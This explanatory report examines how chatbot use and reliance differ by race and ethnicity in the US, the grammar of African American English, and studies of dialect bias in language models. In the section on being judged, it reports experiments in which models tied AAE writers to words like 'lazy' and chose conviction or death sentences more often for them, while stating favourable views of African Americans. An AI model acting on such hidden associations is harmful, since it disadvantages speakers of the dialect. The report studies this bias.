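# Chatbot use by race and ethnicity, and what it means when models work worse for speakers of non-standard English

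## Dialect, race and the ways a chatbot can fail its users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini let people converse with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate written replies. In the United States, some surveys find that Black and Hispanic people use chatbots, or depend on them, more than White people do. Researchers have also found that LLMs answer questions less accurately in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, than when the same questions are in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and that dominates published text. Together, these findings suggest an argument about fairness: some groups rely on chatbots more than others, and chatbots work worse for the way some members of those groups write, so those members bear more harm than either finding alone would suggest.

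The argument is short, but it needs five things to be true:

1. Black and Hispanic Americans use chatbots at higher rates than White Americans (adoption).
2. They also depend on chatbots more: they turn to them more often, hand over more of a task, accept the answers more readily or have fewer alternatives (reliance).
3. The people who rely most are also people who write to chatbots in a non-standard variety. Surveys ask about race and tests vary the dialect, so something has to connect the two.
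4. Models perform worse on the same request in that variety, by enough to matter (the dialect gap).
5. Heavy reliance and poor performance compound each other in the same person's life.

Even if all five premises hold, they don't settle what developers owe people with poor access to doctors, tutors and lawyers, for whom a flawed chatbot may still be better than nothing. The third premise is the easiest to overlook, and it depends on what AAE is and who speaks it.

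### The grammar of African American English

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular patterns of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Everyone speaks at least one. SAE is the dialect with official prestige in the United States, and the label "non-standard" describes the social standing of the others, not their correctness. The line between a dialect and a language is largely political. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) points out that speakers of different Chinese "dialects" often cannot understand each other, while Swedes and Norwegians, who have separate "languages", generally can. The society passed the resolution weeks after the school board of Oakland, California, drew worldwide ridicule for proposing to take its Black pupils' home speech into account in the classroom. The resolution calls that speech "systematic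 and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". That judgment followed extensive research. Labov wrote in *Literacy Among African-American Youth* that after thirty years of study, linguists knew more about AAE than about any other form of spoken English.

AAE developed among enslaved Africans and their descendants, who encountered British dialects of English, African languages and sometimes creoles. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) describes how these merged over generations into a variety with regional differences and a shared core. Linguists disagree about how much each source contributed, and the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, sets out their accounts. AAE's rules are clearer than its history, and three of them matter especially when a person or program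 interprets AAE by the rules of SAE.

In African American English, the habitual *be* marks something that happens repeatedly. *Sue be singing* means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. Standard American English expresses this with the simple present or an adverb. Someone who types "my chest be hurting" to a chatbot is reporting pain that keeps coming back. If the chatbot treats *be* as a mistake for *is*, it will take theport to mean that the user's chest hurts now, and miss the recurrence that a doctor would want to know about.

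People make this mistake too. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Pullum criticizes a December 1996 column by William Raspberry of the Washington Post, himself African American, who mocked the Oakland plan with an invented cab driver. The driver asks, "What you be talkin' 'bout," meaning right now. A speaker of AAE would leave out the *be*, because with it the question is about what the other man habitually talks about. Pullum finds four misuses of *be* in the column's thirty-two words of AAE dialogue. Such errors are possible only because AAE has its own rules and is not simply SAE with mistakes.

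AAE speakers can also drop forms of *to be*, as in *She happy* for "She is happy", but only in the present tense. They keep the verb if the subject is *I*, if they stress or negate the verb, or if it comes at the start of a clause or the end of a phrase. So *I'm all right*, *I was cool* and *what color he is* all keep their verbs. Russian, Arabic and Hungarian speakers drop the same verb under comparable rules, and SAE speakers come close when they shorten *is* to a single consonant in "she's happy". One sentence in APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker* has both features: *She be telling people she eight*. The *be* has to stay because it means "always" or "generally", while the *is* before *eight* can be dropped.

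AAE also uses negative concord, which critics call double negation. SAE marks a negative once, while AAE also makes the indefinite words negative, so "I haven't ever seen anything like it" becomes *I ain't never seen nothin' like it*. Critics commonly object that two negatives make a positive. Pullum replies that this sentence has three, so by their reasoning it would still be negative. Cockney and many other working-class dialects of English also use negative concord, as does Italian, where *Non ha telefonato nessuno*, literally "not has telephoned no one", is the ordinary way to say that nobody called. A reader who assumes that the negatives in *He didn't see nothing* cancel out will take the sentence to mean the opposite of what the speaker meant.

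With a stressed *been*, *She BEEN married* means that she is married and has been for a long time. Typed text doesn't show the stress, so an SAE reader may well conclude that she is no longer married.

### Who speaks it

Papers on dialect and LLMs tend to repeat that African American English (AAE) has more than 30 million speakers and that about 80% of African Americans speak it. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which found that accuracy fell by more than a tenth on average when AAE speakers reworded the questions, gives the figures as "around 33 million people worldwide and approximately 80%". The sentence containing them also mentions discrimination and cites four works. Three are studies of housing and pay, which leaves Rosina Lippi-Green's 1997 book *English with an Accent* as the most likely source.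 Somebody may have calculated the number of speakers by multiplying an old percentage by a newer population count, since 33 million is 80% of about 41 million, roughly the Black population of the United States in 2020.

The 80% share is best taken as an informed guess. APiCS Online's *Size of speaker community*, an entry on this very question, states that there is "no documentation" of how many people speak AAE. It also gives a half-remembered figure of 80,000, which it marks as uncertain and which is far too low to use.

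One difficulty is that the estimate depends on who is counted. The atlas's survey chapter ties AAE to the working class and notes that research in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent males, especially in inner cities. *Middle-Class African American English*, by Weldon, discusses how that focus sidelined middle-class speakers who move easily between AAE and SAE. Including them raises the total. An unsigned web page, *African American Vernacular English (AAVE)*, puts the share at 80–90% but adds "at least in some settings". The page is a weak source, but this is a good qualification that Lin and colleagues' sentence lacks.

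People who speak AAE do not use its distinctive grammar in every sentence. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, searched 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers for five grammatical features, including the three above. They chose interviews in which an African American interviewer had a close relationship with the speaker, which should encourage the use of AAE. Even so, 37 of the 100 excerpts contained none of the five features, and habitual *be* appeared in only 14 of the 500 turns. Counting pronunciation and vocabulary as well would identify more AAE. Still, someone who speaks AAE at home may send a chatbot many messages with little AAE in them, especially if they code-switch (change variety to suit the listener) when talking to a machine.

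Race and dialect therefore overlap only partly. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), an early study of how language software handles AAE on Twitter, notes that some African Americans do not speak AAE and some AAE speakers are not African American. Children learn the variety from the people around them, and Raspberry's cab driver shows that being African American does not by itself mean knowing the grammar. A survey that records only respondents' race does not show whether they speak AAE, let alone whether they type it.

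The mismatch is wider for Hispanic Americans. The surveys include them, but results from tests on AAE mostly do not apply to them. Their English may be SAE, Chicano English or a second language, and the gap measured on AAE is a poor guide to the gap for any of these. Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English also have regular patterns that differ from SAE, and *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) examines such varieties alongside AAE. A Nigerian immigrant in Houston counts as Black in a US survey but may write Nigerian English with no trace of AAE.

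### Three kinds of harm

One complaint about chatbots is that they work worse for some people, and other complaints need different evidence. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022) reviews computing research on harm and sorts the harms into five types, three of which bear on dialect.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for one group of users than for another. Shelby and colleagues cite speech recognition systems that made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for White speakers. Users harmed in this way may get frustrated, have to rephrase what they said, or lose whatever the product was supposed to provide.

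Allocational harm (Shelby and colleagues write "allocative") occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, as when job-matching software ranks men's résumés above other people's. Representational harm occurs when a system reproduces demeaning or distorted beliefs about a group. One example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returns disproportionately many pictures of Black women, which is harmful even if nobody loses a job because of it.

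De Timmerman and colleagues use an older division from Blodgett and colleagues (2020), which includes only representational and allocational harms. Under that division, a model that misreads AAE does representational harm by treating the variety as deviant, and material losses may follow. The third category is useful because it covers a simpler kind of harm. A student who gets a wrong answer to a math problem because of how they worded it has received worse service, regardless of what the model has learned about people who talk that way.

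The argument from reliance is mainly about quality of service, but the kinds of harm overlap. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that poor service can lead to the other two kinds. In their view, as LLMs enter the workplace, people whom the tools serve badly may earn less, and language varieties that the tools cannot handle get erased. They also cite evidence that prompts in non-standard dialects can draw condescending replies, which add representational harm to the poor service.

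### Being served and being judged

A person who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form is using the model, but a company that runs applicants' writing through an LLM to decide whom to interview is using it to judge people who may never have opened a chatbot. This difference matters for the fifth premise. The harm from bad service can grow as users rely more on chatbots, while the harm from being judged grows as employers, landlords and courts rely more on LLMs. Giving up chatbots would not make a person any safer from that second harm.

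The best-known evidence of dialect bias in LLMs concerns how they judge a dialect's speakers. It comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues), published in Nature in August 2024. The researchers adapted the matched guise, a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. They replaced the listeners with twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the recordings with tweets, including 2,019 in AAE with SAE translations. A model might see "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in one run and "I am so happy" in another. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers measured how likely the models were to describe the writer with particular words.

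The models associated AAE with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted in 68.7% of AAE cases and 62.1% of SAE cases. In hypothetical sentencing for first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases. But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favorable adjectives. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* adds that preliminary tests on Indian and Appalachian English found similar but milder biases.

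No court works like that, and Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the tasks. The models are also old. The newest was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the percentages should not be taken to describe current chatbots. But researchers have kept finding the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matching tweets, first separately and then in direct comparison, and found more dialect bias in the direct comparison.

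In a 2024 study, Hofmann and colleagues found that the larger models they tested were better at processing text in African American English (AAE) but also more prejudiced against the people who wrote it. Training on human feedback made the models' statements about African Americans more flattering but left their hidden associations largely unchanged. A developer could therefore narrow the accuracy gap for AAE speakers who use a chatbot without reducing the prejudice against those whose job applications the same model processes.

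## Which racial and ethnic groups use chatbots more

The argument rests on the premise that Black and Hispanic Americans use chatbots at higher rates than White Americans, but survey results conflict. In a January 2025 national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 66% of Hispanic adults and 57% of Black adults used LLMs, compared with 47% of White adults. Ford and Ford's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (2026) analyzed a government survey from five months later and found higher use among White adults than among either of the other groups. Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) found that rates for the three groups were within three percentage points of one another, while the rate for Asian adults was much higher.

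NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, also surveyed people about AI in their personal lives for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) gives Pew's survey figures for teenagers.

| Survey | Date | Sample | What counts as use | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Ever uses AI chatbots | 70% | 49% | 49% | 46% |
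| NORC | November 2025 | 1,090 adults | Uses AI for personal activities at least occasionally | – | 69% | – | 58% |
| Faverio and Sidoti (Pew) | September–October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | Ever uses AI chatbots | – | 68% | 69% | 58% |
| Ford and Ford (Census Bureau data) | June 2025 | 7,209 adults | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 78% | 45% | 52% | 57% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center (Elon) | January 2025 | 939 adults | Ever uses LLMs | – | 66% | 57% | 47% |

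A dash means there is no separate figure. NORC combined everyone who was neither Hispanic nor White into one group, whose rate was 69%, and Pew surveyed too few Asian teenagers to report a figure for them. In Pew's surveys, Hispanic people can be of any race, while the other columns include only non-Hispanic people who report a single race. Someone who is Black and Hispanic therefore counts only as Hispanic, and a non-Hispanic person who reports being both Black and White appears in neither the Black nor the White column.

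In Pew's figures, 47% of Asian adults, 26% of Hispanic adults, 24% of Black adults and 20% of White adults use chatbots daily, which is much the same order as for overall use. Dividing daily use by overall use shows that about 67% of Asian users, 53% of Hispanic users, 49% of Black users and 43% of White users use them every day. The Black and Hispanic lead over White adults is a little clearer in daily use than in overall use, but is only four to six points. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found a smaller Hispanic lead in daily personal use of AI, with 19% of Hispanic adults, 16% of White adults and 27% of everyone else using it daily.

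### Small samples and a puzzle in the Census data

The biggest Black and Hispanic leads among adults come from the smallest sample. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the polling firm SSRS screened 939 members of its panel for Elon University to estimate how many adults use LLMs, then interviewed 500 users. If the 939 mirrored the adult population, roughly 160 were Hispanic and 110 were Black. The margins of error for groups of those sizes are about seven and nine points, and weighting usually widens them. The 19-point Hispanic lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ten-point Black lead is near the limit of what chance could produce.

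The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey has a much larger sample, but two analyses of it disagree on whether Black or Hispanic adults have the higher usage rate. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports 50.3% for Hispanic adults and 46.6% for Black adults, while Ford and Ford report 45.2% for Hispanic adults and 52.2% for Black adults. USAFacts' rates for Asian adults (78.3%) and White adults (57.3%) are nearly the same as Ford and Ford's.

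Neither publication explains the difference. The Black and Hispanic labels may have been accidentally swapped in Ford and Ford's data, where Black adults make up 14.2% of the sample and Hispanic adults only 11.7%, although Hispanic adults outnumber Black adults in the United States. Swapping them back would bring both rates within two points of those from USAFacts. This is a guess, and the two analyses may instead have classified people who are both Black and Hispanic differently. In both analyses, the rates for Black and Hispanic adults are 5 to 12 points below the rate for White adults.

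### What each survey counted

The Census question was about households. Ford and Ford counted respondents as non-users if they ticked "No one in my household has used an AI tool", so a grandmother who has never used a chatbot counts as a user if her grandson did his homework with one last month. Hispanic households are larger than White ones on average, so this wording should raise the Hispanic rate more, but it is still lower than the White rate. A question about individuals would probably have shown a wider gap, so the household wording makes the conflict with Elon and NORC harder to explain.

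The word "AI" may matter more, because the Census list of uses includes AI that is "integrated into another product you use", which about a fifth of respondents ticked. Someone whose only AI is a summary feature in office software counts as a user in the Census survey but may not in Pew's, which names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples.

The way a survey asks about AI use can change the result by more than most of the racial gaps in chatbot use. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. A month later, the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), which asked about 11 specific tasks, found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job.

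The gap between Hispanic and White adults also depends on whether the use is personal or for work. In NORC's August 2025 figures, Hispanic adults were ahead in personal use (65% to 55%) but behind at work (39% to 50%). The Census measure combines uses at home and at work, so a lower rate at work can hide a higher rate at home. By November Hispanic adults were no longer behind at work, because their rate had risen to 53% while the White rate rose by one point. A rise of 14 points in under three months is probably part real change and part sampling noise. The Hispanic lead in personal use was much steadier, at 12 points in April, 10 in August and 11 in November. Together, those three results are better evidence than any one of the small samples alone.

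The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) announced the household data in April 2026, two months after Pew's survey, but the answers date from June 2025. Chatbot use grew quickly between the two surveys. NORC found that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Over those months, personal use rose by 12 points among Hispanic adults, 13 among White adults and 15 among everyone else. Because use grew by similar amounts in each group, timing explains why the surveys report different levels of use better than it explains why they rank the groups differently.

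Pew's Asian figure covers only Asian adults who speak English, and immigrants who don't may well use chatbots less. But even if Pew left out a quarter of all Asian adults and none of them used a chatbot, the rate for all Asian adults would still be about 53%, above the 49% for Black and Hispanic adults. The restriction could be exaggerating the Asian lead considerably, but it is unlikely to have created it.

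### Age and income pull in opposite directions

Black and Hispanic adults are younger than White adults on average, so they should use chatbots somewhat more even if race makes no difference. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. If two groups used ChatGPT at exactly these rates, but two-thirds of the adults in one group were under 50 and only half in the other, about 47% of the first group and 43% of the second would use it. That gap is larger than the three points that separate Black and Hispanic adults from White adults in Pew's survey.

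Black and Hispanic adults have lower incomes and fewer degrees on average, which lowers their rates of AI use. In Ford and Ford's data, the share of adults in households that used AI rises from 39% at the lowest incomes to 76% at $150,000 and above. The share also rises with education, from 42% for people who never went to college to 80% for those with graduate degrees.

A group's chatbot use relative to other groups depends on which influence is stronger, and the surveys differ sharply on income. In Elon's survey, 53% of adults with household incomes under $50,000 used LLMs, compared with 57% of those at $100,000 and above. The gap between the same two brackets is about 30 points in the Census data. NORC falls in between, with a gap of about 21 points between households under $30,000 and those at $100,000 or more. Hispanic adults compare less favorably with White adults as the income gap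 widens. They are furthest ahead in Elon's survey, ahead by less in NORC's, and behind in the Census data.

Three surveys are too few to prove that this is the cause, but it probably explains more of the disagreement than any other difference between them. Recruitment may also play a part. SSRS drew on people who had already agreed to answer surveys, nearly all of them online. Poorer people who join such a panel may be more at ease with new technology than those who don't, which would make the effect of income look smaller. The Census Bureau sampled from its master list of addresses, but its survey was also online, so it doesn't fully avoid this problem.

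### What remains after adjustment

Statistical adjustment estimates the gap that would remain between people who are alike in other ways. Ford and Ford used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether each adult's household had used AI. The predictors were age, income, education, sex, race, working from home and living in a metropolitan area. The adjusted gap for Asian adults is the average change in the predicted probability when race changes from White to Asian and the other predictors stay the same. The ranges below are derived from Ford and Ford's published test statistics.

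| Compared with White adults | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment | Approximate 95% range after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +21 points | +10 points | +4 to +17 |
| Hispanic | −12 points | −4 points | −11 to +3 |
| Black | −5 points | −2 points | −15 to +10 |

About half of the Asian lead remains after adjustment and is statistically significant. Asian adults also still led in Pew's survey after a similar adjustment for gender, age, income and education. The agreement is reassuring because the two surveys differ in almost every other way.

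The Black and Hispanic gaps shrink by more than half, and neither is statistically significant. Ford and Ford conclude that race "does not appear to be a substantial factor". That is too strong for Asian adults, and the estimate for Black adults is too imprecise to be informative. It ranges from 15 points behind to 10 points ahead, which is compatible with either a large deficit or a lead as big as the one Elon found. If the Black and Hispanic labels are swapped, this imprecise estimate is the one for Hispanic adults.

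*Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative panel of 12,224 US residents twice over a year. According to its abstract, the many groups more likely to use LLMs included men, younger adults, people with higher incomes or a college education, those in analytical occupations and those who lean Democratic. Race is not listed, but an abstract has room only for selected results, so the omission doesn't show that race makes no difference. The gaps the study reports are not closing and in many cases seem to be widening. If the income and education gaps are among those widening, they will increasingly hold down use among Black and Hispanic adults.

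Unadjusted rates matter more than adjusted ones for the argument about harm, because adjusted rates don't show how many Black or Hispanic people a flawed product reaches. If a chatbot misreads a 22-year-old Black user, the harm to her is the same even if young people of every race use chatbots a lot. Adjustment helps explain a gap and predict how it might change as incomes and ages do.

Lower use also doesn't necessarily mean that people have rejected chatbots. Ford and Ford found that, among adults in households that don't use AI, Black and Hispanic respondents were each about 11 percentage points less likely than White respondents to have deliberately opted out, though the difference for Black respondents was only marginally significant. Many may not have had a reason to start, so their use could rise quickly if a school, clinic or employer gave them one.

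### Teenagers

The evidence that Black and Hispanic people use chatbots more than White people is clearest among teenagers. Faverio and Sidoti found that 69% of Black teenagers and 68% of Hispanic teenagers used chatbots, compared with 58% of White teenagers. They also found that 35% of Black, 33% of Hispanic and 22% of White teenagers used them daily. Age differences, which complicate the adult figures, can't explain these gaps because everyone in the survey was between 13 and 17. Income doesn't explain them either. Chatbot use was 56% among teenagers in households earning under $30,000 and 66% among those in households earning $75,000 or more, so income differences alone should have put Black and Hispanic teenagers behind.

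The sample was also better suited to the question than most. According to *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), Ipsos, which ran the survey, reached teenagers through their parents, offered the questions in English and Spanish, and paid Black panelists $40 instead of the usual $10 to encourage them to respond. The report found that Black and Hispanic teenagers also lead in using chatbots for help with schoolwork.

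Black and Hispanic teenagers may use chatbots more partly because they spend more time online in general. In the same survey, 55% of Black teenagers and 52% of Hispanic teenagers said they were online almost constantly, compared with 27% of White teenagers. Black teenagers' lead over White teenagers was also larger for Meta AI (32% to 15%) than for ChatGPT (65% to 55%), which fits this explanation. Meta builds its chatbot into Instagram and WhatsApp, both of which Black teenagers use more than White teenagers do, so some of them may have come across a chatbot in an app they were already using.

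It is unclear whether the lead will last. Pew's two surveys were less than five months apart and used similar questions, but Black respondents led White respondents by 11 percentage points among teenagers and three among adults. If today's teenagers keep their habits as adults, the adult gap will grow. But the gap may narrow as they start work, because Pew found that nearly equal shares of employed adults used chatbots for their jobs (36% of White, 36% of Black and 37% of Hispanic workers).

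### How far the premise holds

Among adults, Asian Americans clearly use chatbots the most. They lead in both surveys that report on them separately, even after adjustment. This complicates an argument about Black and Hispanic users, because if harm simply rose with use, the argument would leave out the group most exposed to a flawed chatbot.

Overall chatbot use is much higher among Black and Hispanic adults than among White adults in Elon's survey, slightly higher in Pew's and lower in the Census data. The evidence of a lead is stronger for Hispanic adults, because NORC found three times in a row that they were ahead in personal use. The only large lead for Black adults comes from a sample of around 110 people. All of these surveys are American, so they don't show which ethnic groups use chatbots most in Britain or elsewhere. Black and Hispanic teenagers in the United States do use chatbots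 more than White teenagers, but for adults this is too uncertain to support much of the argument.

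## Who relies on chatbots, as distinct from trying them

Surveys that ask only whether people ever use a chatbot don't separate occasional users from people who rely on one. Two hypothetical women, Ruth and Dana, would both answer yes. Ruth asks a chatbot for dinner ideas a couple of times a month. She once described a rash to it, doubted the reply and called her doctor. Dana has no health insurance and no regular doctor. Several nights a week she asks a chatbot about her son's asthma, including whether his cough needs a trip to the emergency room, and she does what it suggests. A wrong answer could put Dana's son in danger, while Ruth would probably catch it.

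Reliance is how much a person depends on chatbots. Dana relies on hers more than Ruth does in four ways, all of which researchers can measure:

1. She uses it more often (frequency).
2. She hands over more of the task, including the decision itself (share of the task).
3. She acts on its answers without checking them (acceptance).
4. She has nobody else to ask (lack of alternatives).

Frequent use and reliance don't always go together. A programmer may consult a chatbot fifty times a day and test every line of code it writes. Someone else may ask only one question all year, about whether a chest pain can wait until Monday, and act on the answer.

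Reliance also differs from trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people scrutinize chatbots' answers in real conversations, follows earlier research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. A person may distrust a chatbot and still act on its advice because no other advice is available at two in the morning. Reliance is not always a mistake. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) uses "overreliance" for accepting a wrong answer and "underreliance" for rejecting a right one. Underreliance can also cause harm, for example when someone ignores good advice about asthma.

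Daily use of chatbots in general separates Black, Hispanic and White adults only slightly. The differences are larger for particular kinds of use.

### Schoolwork

Racial differences in reliance are clearest in how much of their schoolwork teenagers do with a chatbot's help. McClain and colleagues report the results of Pew's autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 teenagers. The percentages below are shares of all teenagers in each group, including those who never use chatbots.

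| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used chatbots for help with schoolwork | 60% | 62% | 49% |
| Do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| Find chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork | 38% | 32% | 22% |
| Feel extremely or very confident using chatbots | 37% | 26% | 23% |
| Have sought emotional support or advice from chatbots | 21% | 13% | 8% |

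Black teenagers were about 1.2 times as likely as White teenagers to have used a chatbot for schoolwork at all, but three times as likely to use one for all or most of it. Among teenagers who used chatbots for schoolwork, about 30% of Black, 26% of Hispanic and 12% of White teenagers used them for all or most of it. A survey that measured only whether teenagers had used a chatbot would miss most of this difference.

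Pew's question does not define "help". A student who asks a chatbot to explain every algebra problem and then solves each one herself could say she does all her schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and so could a student who has it write every essay he submits. The figures are therefore a better measure of how many of their assignments teenagers use chatbots for than of how much of each assignment the chatbot does.

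Income explains some of the racial gap. In households earning under $30,000 a year, 20% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots, compared with 15% in households earning between $30,000 and $75,000 and 7% in households above that. Black and Hispanic teenagers are more likely to live in poorer households. But if income were the only influence, the 18% rate among Black teenagers would require at least 60% of them to live in households earning under $30,000, and the real share is far lower. The 6% rate among White teenagers is also slightly below the rate for the richest households, although many White teenagers live in poorer ones. Something besides income must contribute, perhaps differences between schools or in how much help is available at home, but Pew didn't ask about either.

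### News and emotional support

Among adults, racial differences in chatbot use depend on what people use chatbots for. Pew Research Center found that Black, Hispanic and White adults were almost equally likely to use them to search for information, but differed more in using them for news and emotional support.

| Adults who have used chatbots | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
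| To search for information | 66% | 41% | 42% | 39% |
| To get medical advice | 39% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| To get news | 29% | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| For emotional support or advice | 17% | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| For companionship | 9% | 7% | 5% | 2% |

Black adults were about twice as likely as White adults to have sought emotional support from a chatbot, although the two groups were almost equally likely to use chatbots at all. White adults were less likely to use chatbots for news, even after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education.

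Asian adults have the highest rate in every row, largely because so many of them use chatbots. Among chatbot users, about 31% of Black, 27% of Hispanic, 24% of Asian and 15% of White adults had used one for emotional support, so Black users are at least as likely as Asian users to use one for this. For news, Asian users lead at 41%, compared with 37% of Black users.

Teenagers show a similar pattern. Black teenagers were much more likely than White teenagers to have sought emotional support from a chatbot, and more likely to have got news from one (29% versus 15%). Parents' attitudes may contribute. McClain and colleagues found that 27% of Black parents would be comfortable with their teenager seeking emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 18% of Hispanic and 17% of White parents.

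All these questions ask whether someone has ever used a chatbot for a purpose. Someone who typed "I feel awful today" once counts the same as someone who does it every night. The answers identify sensitive uses, but measuring reliance requires asking how often people return.

### Returning for mental health advice

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Over the previous year, 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had sought mental health advice from AI, compared with 12% of White adults. KFF found no racial difference in seeking physical health advice from AI. In Pew's figures, too, Black, Hispanic and White adults differ little on medical advice and more on emotional support.

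Two surveys by researchers at RAND, a research organization, and several universities and hospitals asked young people how often they sought mental health advice from chatbots. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They defined mental health advice broadly, as advice for when someone feels sad, angry, nervous or stressed. About 19% of respondents had asked a chatbot for it, with no significant difference between Black and White respondents. But among those who had asked, the odds of asking at least once a month were 5.45 times as high for Black users as for White users, after adjusting for age, sex, region and other factors.

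The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of White users asked at least monthly, which is roughly what the survey's overall figures imply. Their odds would be 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 5.45 gives Black users odds of 2.34, which is a probability of 70%, so they would be a little over twice as likely as White users to ask at least monthly. They couldn't be five times as likely, because five times 30% is 150%. McBain and colleagues mistakenly treat the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities when they write that Black youth were "over 5 times more likely" to seek advice that often.

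The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.44 to 20.66. If we again assume that 30% of White users come back month after month, the share of Black users who do could be anywhere from 38%, a modest difference, to 90%.

The interval is so wide because the survey had only 94 Black respondents, and just 16 of them had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If 11 of those 16 asked monthly, their odds would be about five times those of White users in the example. If two of the 11 had answered differently, the ratio would drop to three. McBain and colleagues warn that the sample was small and call for follow-up research. The result could also be a fluke. The researchers made 32 comparisons between groups of users, covering how often they asked, whether the advice helped and whether they had told anyone. Only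 this one was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and we would expect one or two significant results by chance alone.

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier survey, of 1,058 people of the same ages, from February and March 2025. It pointed to a different problem, that Black users were less likely than White users to find the advice helpful. Their odds of finding it helpful were 0.15 times those of White users (interval 0.04 to 0.65). Most Black users could still have found it helpful. If 95% of White users did, for example, this ratio would mean that about 74% of Black users did too.

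The two papers shouldn't be combined to support the argument about reliance, even though together they seem to describe people who keep returning to a service that serves them badly. The dissatisfaction in the earlier survey did not recur in the later one, where all 16 Black users gave the same answer about helpfulness. That answer was almost certainly that the advice had helped, because only 8% of all users said it hadn't. The earlier survey had 103 Black respondents, of whom perhaps 13 or 14 had sought advice if they did so at the average rate. With so few Black users in either survey, neither can support much on its own.

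*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49, including 244 Black and 354 Hispanic respondents. The odds of using AI for mental health support at least weekly were about 2.1 times as high for Black respondents as for White respondents, and 1.4 times as high for Hispanic respondents. These differences remained after adjustment for income, education, employment, symptoms, past counseling and other factors.

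Ueda and colleagues also counted heavy users, who turned to AI for mental health support every day, or on fewer days for longer. Someone who used it three or four days a week, for example, had to spend at least an hour a day on it. Black respondents had 2.8 times the odds of being heavy users that White respondents had, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Because only 5.5% of the sample used AI this heavily, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities, so Black respondents were more than twice as likely to be heavy users. Hispanic and White respondents did not clearly differ.

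This survey's overall rate of use is much too high to apply to the public. About 35% of respondents used AI for mental health support in a typical week, whereas KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 and 18% of those aged 30 to 49 had done so at any time in the past year. Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel, whose members probably use AI more than most people, and their invitations mentioned seeking help with mental health. The comparison between racial groups is more useful because everyone came from the same panel and saw the same invitation. It is the best evidence that Black adults return to chatbots for mental health support more often than White adults.

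### Having no one else to ask

Chatbots matter more to people who can't get help elsewhere, and the KFF poll shows that some users can't. In the poll, 30% of uninsured adults had sought mental health advice from AI, compared with 14% of insured adults. The poll found no such difference for physical health advice.

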